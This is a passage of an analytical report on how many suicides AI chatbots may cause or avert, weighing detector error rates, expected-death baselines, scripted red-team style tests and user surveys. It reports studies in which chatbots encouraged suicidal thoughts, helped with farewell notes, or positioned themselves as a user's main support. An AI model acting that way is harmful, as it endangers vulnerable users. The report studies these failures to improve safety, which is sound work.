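Take a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) show real signs of planning or intent, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Specificity | People correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
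|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99% | 1,350 | about 10,000 | 12% |

False alarms also inflate the count. At 99% specificity, the detector flags about 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share. Analysts can correct for this if they know how accurate the detector is:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

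OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It does not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the 0.15% figure for detection errors. If 0.15% is the raw flagged share and sensitivity is 90%, then about 445,000 people a week showed real signs at a specificity of 99.9%, or about 1.2 million at 99.99%. If there were no false alarms but the detector found only half the real cases, 2.4 million people showed real signs. The headline figure could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

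Specificity this high is difficult to achieve and verify. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis detector made by Verily, a health technology company that funded the study and employs most of the team. The detector had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis. Its specificity fell to 85.9% on 794 messages from an outside dataset. The researchers project that if 0.5% of messages were crises, 38% of flags would be correct at the accuracy measured on their own data, but only 3% at the accuracy measured on the outside data. If 0.15% were crises, the same calculation gives about 16% and 1%, respectively.

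The lower projections are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because the outside messages came from a collection about suicide and self-harm. Many of the harmless ones probably resembled crisis messages, whereas most people ask an assistant about things like recipes or spreadsheets. The higher projections may be too optimistic, because the harmless messages in Verily's own set were about things like appointments and insurance, while real users also paste in song lyrics, write crime novels and make dark jokes.

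Nelson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's public moderation tool, which may differ from whatever OpenAI used for its estimate. On Verily's messages, the tool flagged one of 900 harmless messages and missed 523 of 900 crises. That single false alarm is consistent with a specificity anywhere from 99.4% to almost 100%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, anywhere from one in ten flags to nearly all of them would be correct. Narrowing this range would take a test set with many thousands of harmless messages.

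A detector that is accurate on single messages can still be poor at counting users, because errors add up across each person's messages. If specificity is 99.9% per message and errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 5% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Human checks on random samples would resolve much of the uncertainty. Reviewers would read some flagged conversations to see how many are real cases, and some unflagged ones to see how many the detector missed. Looking for missed cases takes the most work. In the example with 99.9% specificity, only about one unflagged user in 6,700 is a missed case, so reading the conversations of 20,000 such users would uncover about three. Staff would also have to read private conversations of people who gave no sign of danger. OpenAI may not have enough staff for this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside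 the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages.

### How many users would die anyway

An observed-to-expected analysis compares the deaths counted among users with the number expected from background rates alone. Fortune (2025) cites World Health Organization data showing about 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. With 900 million users, the weekly number would be about 1,560.

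Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made nearly the same calculation in an interview with Tucker Carlson, which The Singju Post (2025) dates to 10 September 2025. Fortune reports that he started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and concluded that about 1,500 may have talked to it and still died. "We probably didn't save their lives," Altman said.

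Altman's figure of 1,500 deaths is not based on data about conversations. The 10% is a guess at how many people use ChatGPT for anything at all, so many of the 1,500 may never have mentioned suicide to it. The figure also cannot measure harm or failure to help, because it assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. The calculation would give 1,500 whether ChatGPT had caused 300 of those deaths or none, and even if it had saved 5,000 other people that week.

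A more useful figure would be how many of the users who died had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts. Robert Litman estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that applied to all 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs, about 400 of them would die each week. At the world average rate, about two would. The true number is probably in between, because the 1.2 million are likely to include people in great danger, people at much lower risk and false alarms. Until someone narrows this 200-fold range, nobody can say whether a given number of deaths after such conversations is high or low.

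No company appears to have linked its accounts to death records, so there is also no observed number of deaths to compare with the expected one. Even with that link, the comparison could not detect a net effect of a few hundred deaths a year in either direction. With 72,000 expected deaths a year, random variation would rarely change the total by more than about 500. An error in the background rate would matter more, since raising it from 9.0 to 9.1 per 100,000 adds 800 expected deaths.

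The world suicide rate is also wrong for ChatGPT's users. It includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, and it weights countries by population rather than by their share of users. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, which has roughly 50,000 suicides a year, or about 15 per 100,000 people. Applying that rate to 144 million American users raises the expected deaths among them from about 250 a week to about 410. The increase of 160 deaths a week is nearly five times the total number of suits in the California proceedings against OpenAI. Analysts could also adjust for age and sex, but they would still not know how many users were already struggling when they started using ChatGPT.

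### Is the rate of poor replies falling?

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, includes a case study that is the most ambitious attempt to estimate a trend from OpenAI's percentages. The press-based databases contained only a handful of cases in which an assistant encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, so the researchers estimated the number of such US conversations from other sources.

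They took ChatGPT's weekly users for each month, interpolating where figures were missing, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the numbers up to all assistants. Keeping only the 18% of users in the United States gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a crisis conversation each week, on every platform and throughout both years. They also assumed that 60% of these conversations went badly through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

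| US conversations | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| About suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Poorly handled | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share poorly handled | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these figures, assistants became safer per conversation while the number of bad conversations grew. But the fall from 60% to 33% comes from the assumed failure rates, so the main finding is wrong if those rates are wrong. User numbers affect the fall only by giving busier months more weight.

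The researchers' figures are probably wrong, at least as a description of ordinary conversations. The researchers derived them from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, which the company had selected because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It never published a failure rate for daily use, and the 91% score for the October version of GPT-5 does not imply that this rate is 9%.

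Anthropic's results vary widely with the choice of test. Its older model Claude Opus 4.1 replied appropriately to 97.2% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 56% of longer conversations. When it had to continue real conversations that earlier models had sometimes handled badly, it replied appropriately in 36%. Applied to the 4 million conversations in 2024, these failure rates of 3% to 64% would mean between about 110,000 and 2.6 million poorly handled conversations.

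A trend can still be accurate despite this problem if failures in ordinary traffic fall in proportion to failures on the hard tests. If the real failure rates were a tenth of the assumed ones throughout, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the share would still fall by almost half. Between August and October 2025, failures on OpenAI's automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. The company reports a similar drop of 65% for live traffic, which gives some support to the assumption that the two fall in proportion.

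The earlier and larger change, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, has no such check, and OpenAI's own clinicians point to a smaller improvement. They found that the October version gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on hard suicide and self-harm cases, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction. If the clinicians were right and the October rate was 8%, the rate for GPT-4o would have been about 17%. That would mean roughly 0.7 million poorly handled conversations in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The total would grow about two and a half times, and the share of conversations handled poorly would fall only from 17% to about 14%. This is a rough check, because the clinicians and the automated test may have judged different conversations.

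If the researchers' assumptions hold, the problem was shrinking by the end of 2025, although the yearly totals make it look as if it was still growing. Combining their inputs month by month gives more than 600,000 poorly handled conversations in July 2025 but only about 130,000 in December. The December figure is about the same as in January 2024, even though the number of American users had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method treats a spike followed by a fall as steady change.

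Other assumptions are hard to check. The 0.15% figure dates from October 2025, and no earlier measurement shows whether it was the same in 2024. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at one stage looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The threefold rise in crisis conversations therefore only restates the growth in users. People who use two assistants may be counted twice, as may conversations that run into a second week. OpenAI's standard is also stricter than the researchers' definition of a poorly handled conversation, because a reply can fail OpenAI's standard without encouraging suicide.

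The researchers express their uncertainty by giving a weight of 58.6% to the rate falling as use grows, 9.8% to it rising and 31.6% to no clear answer. These weights depend on rough margins that they chose themselves, a factor of 2 for the harm estimates and 1.5 for exposure. The margins would not cover a larger error in the failure rates that affected one year more than the other.

Mengesha and colleagues also say that a full analysis must consider net harm. Their figures imply that 1.6 million conversations in 2024 and 8 million in 2025 were not poorly handled, but a reply can meet a company's standard without helping anyone, and a poor reply may do no damage. If, for illustration, every 100,000 poorly handled conversations led to one death and every 100,000 others prevented one, the assistants would have caused 24 deaths and averted 16 in 2024, and caused 40 and averted 80 in 2025. If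 only one death were prevented per 400,000 of the other conversations, the 2025 figures would be 40 caused and 20 averted. Company data on the number and quality of conversations cannot show which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

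## Scripted tests of how chatbots reply

Researchers outside chatbot companies can rarely read users' conversations, so many write their own. A simulated user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and a clinician or another language model scores the reply. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from 2020 to 2025, most of which only audited replies this way. Chatbots generally scored well on empathy, but they seldom asked about risk and often took several turns to suggest human help. Much larger tests followed in 2026, and some of their main results seem to contradict each other.

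### How the tests work

The simulated user can be a fixed list of messages, which makes chatbots easy to compare, or a second language model that plays a character and can react to what the chatbot writes. The simplest tests score one reply to one message. Others run for 10 or 20 turns, because some failures only appear after a long exchange.

Scoring replies by hand is slow, but Mpathic, a Seattle company, had trained clinicians score every reply in a test of 300 role plays, according to GeekWire. Most large tests instead use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its scores with human ones. The judge often agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other, but agreement between clinicians can be weak. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the correlation was 0.49 between the judge's ratings and a clinician's, and 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings.

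For *DistressBench*, a test from the AI data company Scale AI, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians whether individual replies within a conversation were safe. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the researchers dropped the measure. But pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time on whether a reply met a specific written criterion, such as giving the right crisis line. These tests are therefore better at establishing what a reply contains than whether it is safe.

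### When the user declines help

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, an audit by Subigya Nepal and colleagues, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with one of 15 disclosures, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. When the chatbot suggested outside help, the simulated user declined, and kept declining for as long as the suggestions continued, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

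Every conversation included a crisis referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. The chatbots varied widely in how many times they still recommended outside help after the user refused it, from an average of 0.01 times for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The choice of chatbot made far more difference than the severity of the disclosure. Disclosing an intention to die, rather than a passive wish to die, raised the average by only 1.26. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version persisted less. The largest drops were in OpenAI's two lines, where persistence roughly halved. Both Claude lines were already close to zero in the older version.

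The table shows some of the chatbots, from most to least persistent.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety while the user was refusing (% of replies) | Referred again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 97.4 | 78.7 |
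| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 always did. In three-quarters of its conversations, Opus 5.5 also mentioned outside help again after the user had changed the subject to castles, which a counsellor might consider good timing. If persistence were the only measure, however, Gemini would rank as the safest of the 17 chatbots and Opus 5.5 as the most dangerous.

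Two other chatbot behaviors are harder to defend. The chatbots urged users to seek help in 8,818 replies but asked what was stopping them in only 173 (2%) of those, although overcoming such barriers is a central part of training laypeople to help a suicidal person. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. This resembles the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist.

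The script limits how far these results apply. Each simulated user refused in the same words and order, whereas real people explain themselves, hesitate or change their minds.

### Why the headlines disagree

In October 2026, a month after that audit, TIME reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help (Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). This matches the main finding of *DistressBench*, in which Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and a list of criteria for it. Models missed at least one criterion about resources in 35.3% of the conversations in which they met every criterion for recognising the crisis.

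Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the scoring. Missing one item counts as a failure even if the reply gives a crisis line. The researchers examined 200 of the failing conversations and found that 5.5% offered no route to human help. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, the chatbots probably gave some kind of referral in roughly 98% of the recognised crises, close to the 99.7% in the September audit.

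*DistressBench* also scores only the last reply, and in 18% of the failing conversations that reply gave no route to help. In some of these, the chatbot had given a referral earlier and did not repeat it. The September audit would count the same behaviour as a success in the first reply and as low persistence afterwards.

The wording of the messages explains some of the remaining difference. The September audit opened with explicit statements, while users only hint at distress in 23% of the *DistressBench* conversations. The 35.3% also leaves out about a third of conversations, in which the model did not meet every criterion for recognising the crisis. The researchers do not report how many of those included a referral. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,046 single messages. Several were generally reliable when users stated a crisis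 outright, but all were weak on indirect signs. Mpathic's role plays gave a similar result for risk that emerges slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Someone who only hints at suicide is therefore probably less likely to receive a referral than the 99.7% suggests.

Differences between products explain little here, because both tests sent messages directly to the models and at least four models were in both. A model's ranking can depend heavily on the test. Two of the shared models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, were near opposite ends of the persistence ranking but scored 69% and 68% on *DistressBench*.

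### Apps and programming interfaces

Most of these tests use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to a model without the consumer app's extra instructions and filters. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much replies differ between the API and the app in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. In March 2026, they sent 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the app, which produced 30,000 replies.

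| | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, all questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| Direct answers, high-risk questions | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Direct answers, very-high-risk questions | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| Direct answers to these two risk groups that included a referral | 64.4% | 73.9% |

Claude directly answered one of the very-high-risk questions all 100 times through the API and never in the app. Testing through the API can therefore make a chatbot look more dangerous than the app most people use. Gemini, however, answered directly slightly more often in its app. API results also matter because other companies use the APIs to build products, including games and educational tools for children, and may not add their own safeguards.

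The referral rates in the table are far below 99.7%, even in the apps, probably mainly because many of the questions ask for facts without disclosing suicidal thoughts, so a model has less reason to offer help. Moving from the API to the app raised the referral rate by about 10 percentage points, whereas the gap between the two studies' API results is about 35 points. Part of that gap may come from the models, since the studies tested different ones six months apart.

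Products differ much more when the comparison includes companion apps. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through public interfaces. A language model played six characters in crisis, all based on life in Singapore. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, and general assistants averaged 5.0. The general assistants ranged from 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for Grok 4.3. The study cannot separate the effect of a companion app's design from that of its underlying model.

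### Rewriting a single reply

In an audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, a language model played the user. It was instructed to steer each of the 810 conversations towards a safety failure, and each conversation ended once the model judged that it had succeeded. The results therefore do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use, but they can still show differences between versions. Newer models generally behaved better than older ones, except for Grok.

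Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes a similar trend in more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, though most still helped too readily with farewell notes. This is compatible with newer versions being quicker to stop recommending a crisis line, so whether newer models are safer depends on the measure.

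Weilnhammer's team also tested how one bad reply affects the rest of a conversation. They took the first reply to score at least 7 out of 10 for concern and made two copies of the conversation up to that point. One copy kept the reply, and the other replaced it with a safer version. The same chatbot then continued both. Across 482 such pairs, replies over the next five turns scored an estimated 0.41 points lower for concern in the copy with the safer reply, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading.

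With a simulated user, researchers can observe what happens both with and without the bad reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an early bad reply makes later ones worse, and that companies should try to catch the first one. However, the effect is small on a ten-point scale, and some of it may come from the scoring, because the judge read the whole preceding conversation and may have rated later replies more harshly after seeing the bad one. Because the user is simulated, the experiment also measures only the chatbot's behaviour and can't show how its replies affect a person's risk of suicide.

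### Hazard and harm

Laboratory toxicology has the same limitation. A test can show that a chemical is a hazard because it damages cells at a certain concentration, but the number of people it harms depends on how many come into contact with it, how much they absorb and how their bodies respond. Scripted tests measure a chatbot's hazard, which is how often a particular version replies badly to particular messages. Company data could show people's exposure to such replies, but evidence on how they respond would still be missing.

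Even the rate of bad replies may differ between tests and real use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of them. On published test questions about suicide and self-harm, Ash failed between 0.4% and 11% of the time, depending on the test. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed only three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, or 0.38% of those that an automatic judge had flagged. These figures are not directly comparable with the test results, because the tests used the model without the separate safety system that real users had, and because clinicians reviewed only flagged conversations and may have missed some failures. Still, like OpenAI's results on difficult conversations, they give some reason to doubt estimates of harm based on test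 failure rates.

A reply score is a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for one that is too rare to study directly. A surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves the outcome that matters, and surrogates have misled doctors before. In the late 1980s, a trial in heart attack survivors found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death, made patients more likely to die. No study appears to have linked chatbots' reply scores to what users later do. Rein and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with real-world harm, and Kelly and colleagues call for research that follows users over time.

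Some results already suggest that higher scores don't always mean better help. When a message asked for advice about the sender's own suicidal thoughts, Grok gave a direct answer every time through the API and never in its app. A test that treats direct answers as dangerous would score the app higher, although a direct answer to this question would usually be advice to contact a crisis line. In *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 (71.6% against 69.4%), but only because it returned fewer blank replies, which score zero. In conversations that both versions answered, the newer one did worse (72.6% against 74.9%). A test that rewards refusal would count a blank reply as a pass.

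A persistence score could mislead in either direction, because nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people decline a first suggestion of outside help. One chatbot repeats the suggestion in every reply, and 600 of them leave in frustration. If 2% of those who leave and 10% of those who stay later contact a service, 52 people get help. A second chatbot drops the subject and continues the conversation, so only 100 leave. If 2% of those who leave and 8% of those who stay later contact a service, 74 people get help, even though this chatbot has the worse persistence score.

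If the 900 people who stay with the second chatbot instead come to rely on it, and only 3% of them seek help elsewhere, its total falls to 29 and the persistent chatbot is better. Each chatbot's persistence score is the same in both cases.

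## Surveys and users' own accounts of being helped

Scripted tests measure a chatbot's replies, but only users can describe what happened to them afterwards. Some say that a chatbot kept them alive. Researchers mainly use surveys to try to count such claims. Surveys also show how many people turn to chatbots when in distress and whether those people have anyone else to talk to.

### Where the 3% comes from

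The best-known estimate of averted harm comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. They emailed a random sample from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Thirty participants (3%) said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, one of whom called it "solely responsible" for their survival.

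The 30 participants brought up suicide without being asked about it, in response to 13 open questions about things like their lives and what they got out of Replika. Others may have had the same experience without mentioning it, so a direct question might have produced a higher figure. The paper is also inconsistent about what the 30 claimed. Its abstract says that Replika halted their suicidal ideation, while its results section says that it stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract's claim is much weaker, because many people have suicidal thoughts that pass without an attempt.

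Nobody knows how many of the 1,006 Replika users surveyed had been suicidal. If 100 had, the 30 who said Replika helped them would be 30% of that group, and if 300 had, they would be 10%. Even if all 30 had been at high risk, Robert Litman's estimate for people at high risk implies that about one of them would have died over the next couple of years without Replika, so 30 reports of help do not mean 30 lives saved.

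The paper's "comparison group" is the other 976 Replika users, so it can't show what would have happened without the app. It does show that the 30 users who made the claim were more likely to report feeling depressed (23%, against 6% of the rest). The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up on Replika within a month. Maples and colleagues found only isolated complaints, such as one participant's feeling of dependence, and warn that selection bias may have made the results look better than they are.

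The product was also unusual in that clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and certain keywords triggered an immediate referral to a crisis line. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's general assistants, or even about today's Replika, which, like Character.AI, did badly in the Singapore-based role plays.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with a direct question about suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review that cites the 3% figure, found no comparable research on young people. The closest later result comes from *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 276 members of the public in Belgium who used chatbots for mental health support. One respondent wrote in suicide prevention as a use. The question was about topics, not outcomes, so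 the response neither confirms nor contradicts the 3%.

### What young Americans report

RAND, a US research organisation, has run two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Both drew on panels that recruit households at random, whereas the Replika survey started from a list of one product's users.

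| | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents (share of those invited) | 1,058 (49.8%) | 1,009 (58.4%) |
| Had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Did so at least monthly, among those users | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Did so at least monthly, among all respondents | about 8.6% | about 8.2% |
| Found the advice somewhat or very helpful, among users | 92.7% | 91.7% |
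| Had told nobody about it, among users | not asked | 63.3% |

Most of the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% came from young people who had used chatbots this way but rarely did so. The share of all young people who did so at least monthly hardly changed. The published percentages also imply that use roughly doubled among 12- to 17-year-olds, from about 8% to 16%, but rose only from 22% to 24% among 18- to 21-year-olds. That comparison is rough because the first survey included just 147 people in the older group.

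The two surveys also differed in ways that could account for part of the rise. The second used only one of the first survey's two panels. It asked about "AI chatbots" rather than generative AI, and it added feeling stressed to the original list of feeling sad, angry or nervous. Neither survey set a time limit, so a person who asked ChatGPT about exam nerves once in 2023 counts as a user in both.

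About nine in ten users found the advice helpful, but two-thirds of those in the second survey called it only "somewhat" helpful, and users who didn't want to call it helpful had no neutral option, only "not helpful". The Belgian survey did offer a neutral answer. Of 73 psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support, 53% called them helpful, 33% were neutral and 14% found them unhelpful. The students differ from RAND's respondents, but many of RAND's "somewhat helpful" answers would probably have been neutral if the form had allowed it.

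More importantly, RAND asked about sadness, anger and nerves, not suicide. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study of adolescents who injure themselves, suggests that ratings for everyday distress may not apply in a crisis. Participants generally liked using AI for ordinary problems, but in acute distress many found it too generic, and some said safety restrictions cut off the conversation they wanted to have.

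A survey that asks about harm gives a very different impression. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of 3,466 US adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one harm related to chatbots. In the same study, 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts, and 14.7% that one had encouraged self-harm. Those percentages are surprisingly high given that newer models rarely encourage suicide explicitly in scripted tests, and teenagers may have counted more kinds of response as encouragement than researchers do. Still, the same teenager could truthfully tell RAND that a chatbot was somewhat helpful and tell the other survey that it had once encouraged self-harm. Because each survey asked only about help or only about harm, nobody can tell how often the same teenager experiences both.

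### What counts as a mental health conversation

Survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as mental health advice. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition matters in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. They used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The share about mental health was 0.21% under a narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. It was 23 times as high, at 4.90%, when the topic only had to come up.

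The broad figure of 4.90% may be far too high. On 370 conversations that two people checked by hand, with a third settling disagreements, the classifier had a specificity of 95%. That is a false alarm rate of 5%, which would be enough to produce the whole figure. The classifier may have done better on the full collection, but the narrow figure is safer to quote as evidence of people seeking help.

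Both percentages are consistent with RAND's 19.2%, which counts people who have ever asked for advice. A person who asks once in hundreds of conversations adds one to RAND's count but almost nothing to a share of conversations. The study did not measure whether anyone benefited. It does show why anyone claiming that "most users were helped" should specify which users and with what, since help with exam nerves is valuable but should not be counted as preventing a suicide.

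### Why feeling helped is weak evidence

A high satisfaction rate is compatible with any plausible number of deaths, because people who died cannot answer a survey and would be too few to change the percentage much. In an invented example, 1,000 people talk to a chatbot during a suicidal crisis, four later die, and 500 of the 996 survivors say it helped. The satisfaction rate is about 50% whether the chatbot caused all four deaths or none.

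Satisfied users are also easier to find. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, recruited 270 adults who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support. Most people who had found it useless or upsetting had stopped using it by then, so their opinions are missing. Collections of volunteered accounts of harm have the opposite bias because they leave out satisfied users. Averaging the two kinds of sample would not cancel the biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

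Respondents don't know what would have happened without the chatbot either. Someone who talked to a chatbot at 2 a.m. and felt better by morning may credit the chatbot, even if the crisis would have passed anyway.

Even an accurate report of feeling better may be a poor guide to safety. RAND's researchers suggest that high ratings may owe more to chatbots' flattery than to the quality of their advice. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* adds that a young person who feels adequately supported may put off telling a parent or professional while their symptoms get worse. Low ratings could also mislead, since a user irritated by repeated referrals might rate the conversation poorly and still phone the crisis line the next day.

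### Replacing human help or reaching people who have none

Whether chatbots help on balance depends heavily on what their users would otherwise have done. Speaking of Suicide (2025) points out that people hid suicidal thoughts long before AI existed, and argues that far fewer would confide in a chatbot that notified the police or a hotline. Even a mediocre chatbot might be an improvement if most users would otherwise have told nobody, but a fairly good one could do harm if it replaced a friend or therapist whom most would have told.

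RAND found that 63.3% of users had told no one about using a chatbot, but this does not show how many had kept their distress to themselves. A teenager can confide in a friend about feeling awful without mentioning ChatGPT. About three in ten users had discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months. Similarly, more than half of the Belgian students were in treatment or had been treated before. Of those, 83% had not told their therapist about the chatbot, though some may have finished treatment before they started using one.

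*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI replaces professional care. In October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel, using an invitation that did not mention AI. About 35% (638 people) used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Of these, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point, and the researchers asked them whether they now saw one less often, as often or more often than before they began using AI.

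| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Less | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| With suicidal ideation in the past year | 120 | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Currently seeing a professional | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Twice as many people reported seeing professionals less often as reported seeing them more often, which is consistent with chatbots replacing professional care. But two-thirds of the 511 were no longer in treatment, and they may have stopped because they recovered, lost their insurance or ran out of money. Among people still in treatment, more reported an increase than a decrease, but this group excludes anyone who quit therapy in favour of a chatbot. The pattern among heavy users is the most worrying in the table,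 especially since people with suicidal ideation had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. It could mean that heavy use displaces therapy, or that people who lose their therapist talk to a chatbot for hours. Ueda and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause.

The survey's question also left out the 127 users who had never seen a professional, for whom a chatbot is most likely to add to the help they get rather than replace it. Some of the other results suggest that these users are a minority, and that chatbots do not appeal mainly to people who are cut off from help. People who had been in counselling had about twice the odds of using AI for support as people who had not, and people with no close friend to confide in were no more likely to use it than anyone else.

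People in suicidal crisis may be different. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help from various sources if they had suicidal thoughts. Chatbots ranked below friends and family, and below professionals. Willingness to use a chatbot was unrelated to willingness to turn to either group overall, but it correlated with willingness to use anonymous online sources. After adjustment for how readily each person sought help in general, people more willing to use chatbots were less willing to turn to friends and more willing to turn to a partner.

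The link with friends could mean that chatbots replace friends, or that people who find it hard to approach friends turn to chatbots instead. It could also be chance, since the study had only 58 participants and many sources to compare. The study measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do in a real crisis. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* describes a pattern called help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

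Older research on internet use gives some support to the idea that online sources reach people whom other help misses. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* describes a study of 290 people from 27 countries. Those who went online for reasons related to suicide were more suicidal than those who did not, felt less supported by their families and were less likely to seek help offline. But people who have others to talk to may still not confide in them, as Sophie Rottenberg's case shows.

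Both things are probably happening, and a small amount of replaced help could cancel out a large amount of new help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people tell a chatbot they are suicidal, and 800 of them would otherwise have told nobody. If the chatbot prevents one death for every 200 of those 800, it prevents four deaths. The other 200 would have told someone able to help. If talking to the chatbot instead leads to one additional death for every 50 of them, it causes four deaths, and the net effect is zero.

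### Collecting reports of benefit properly

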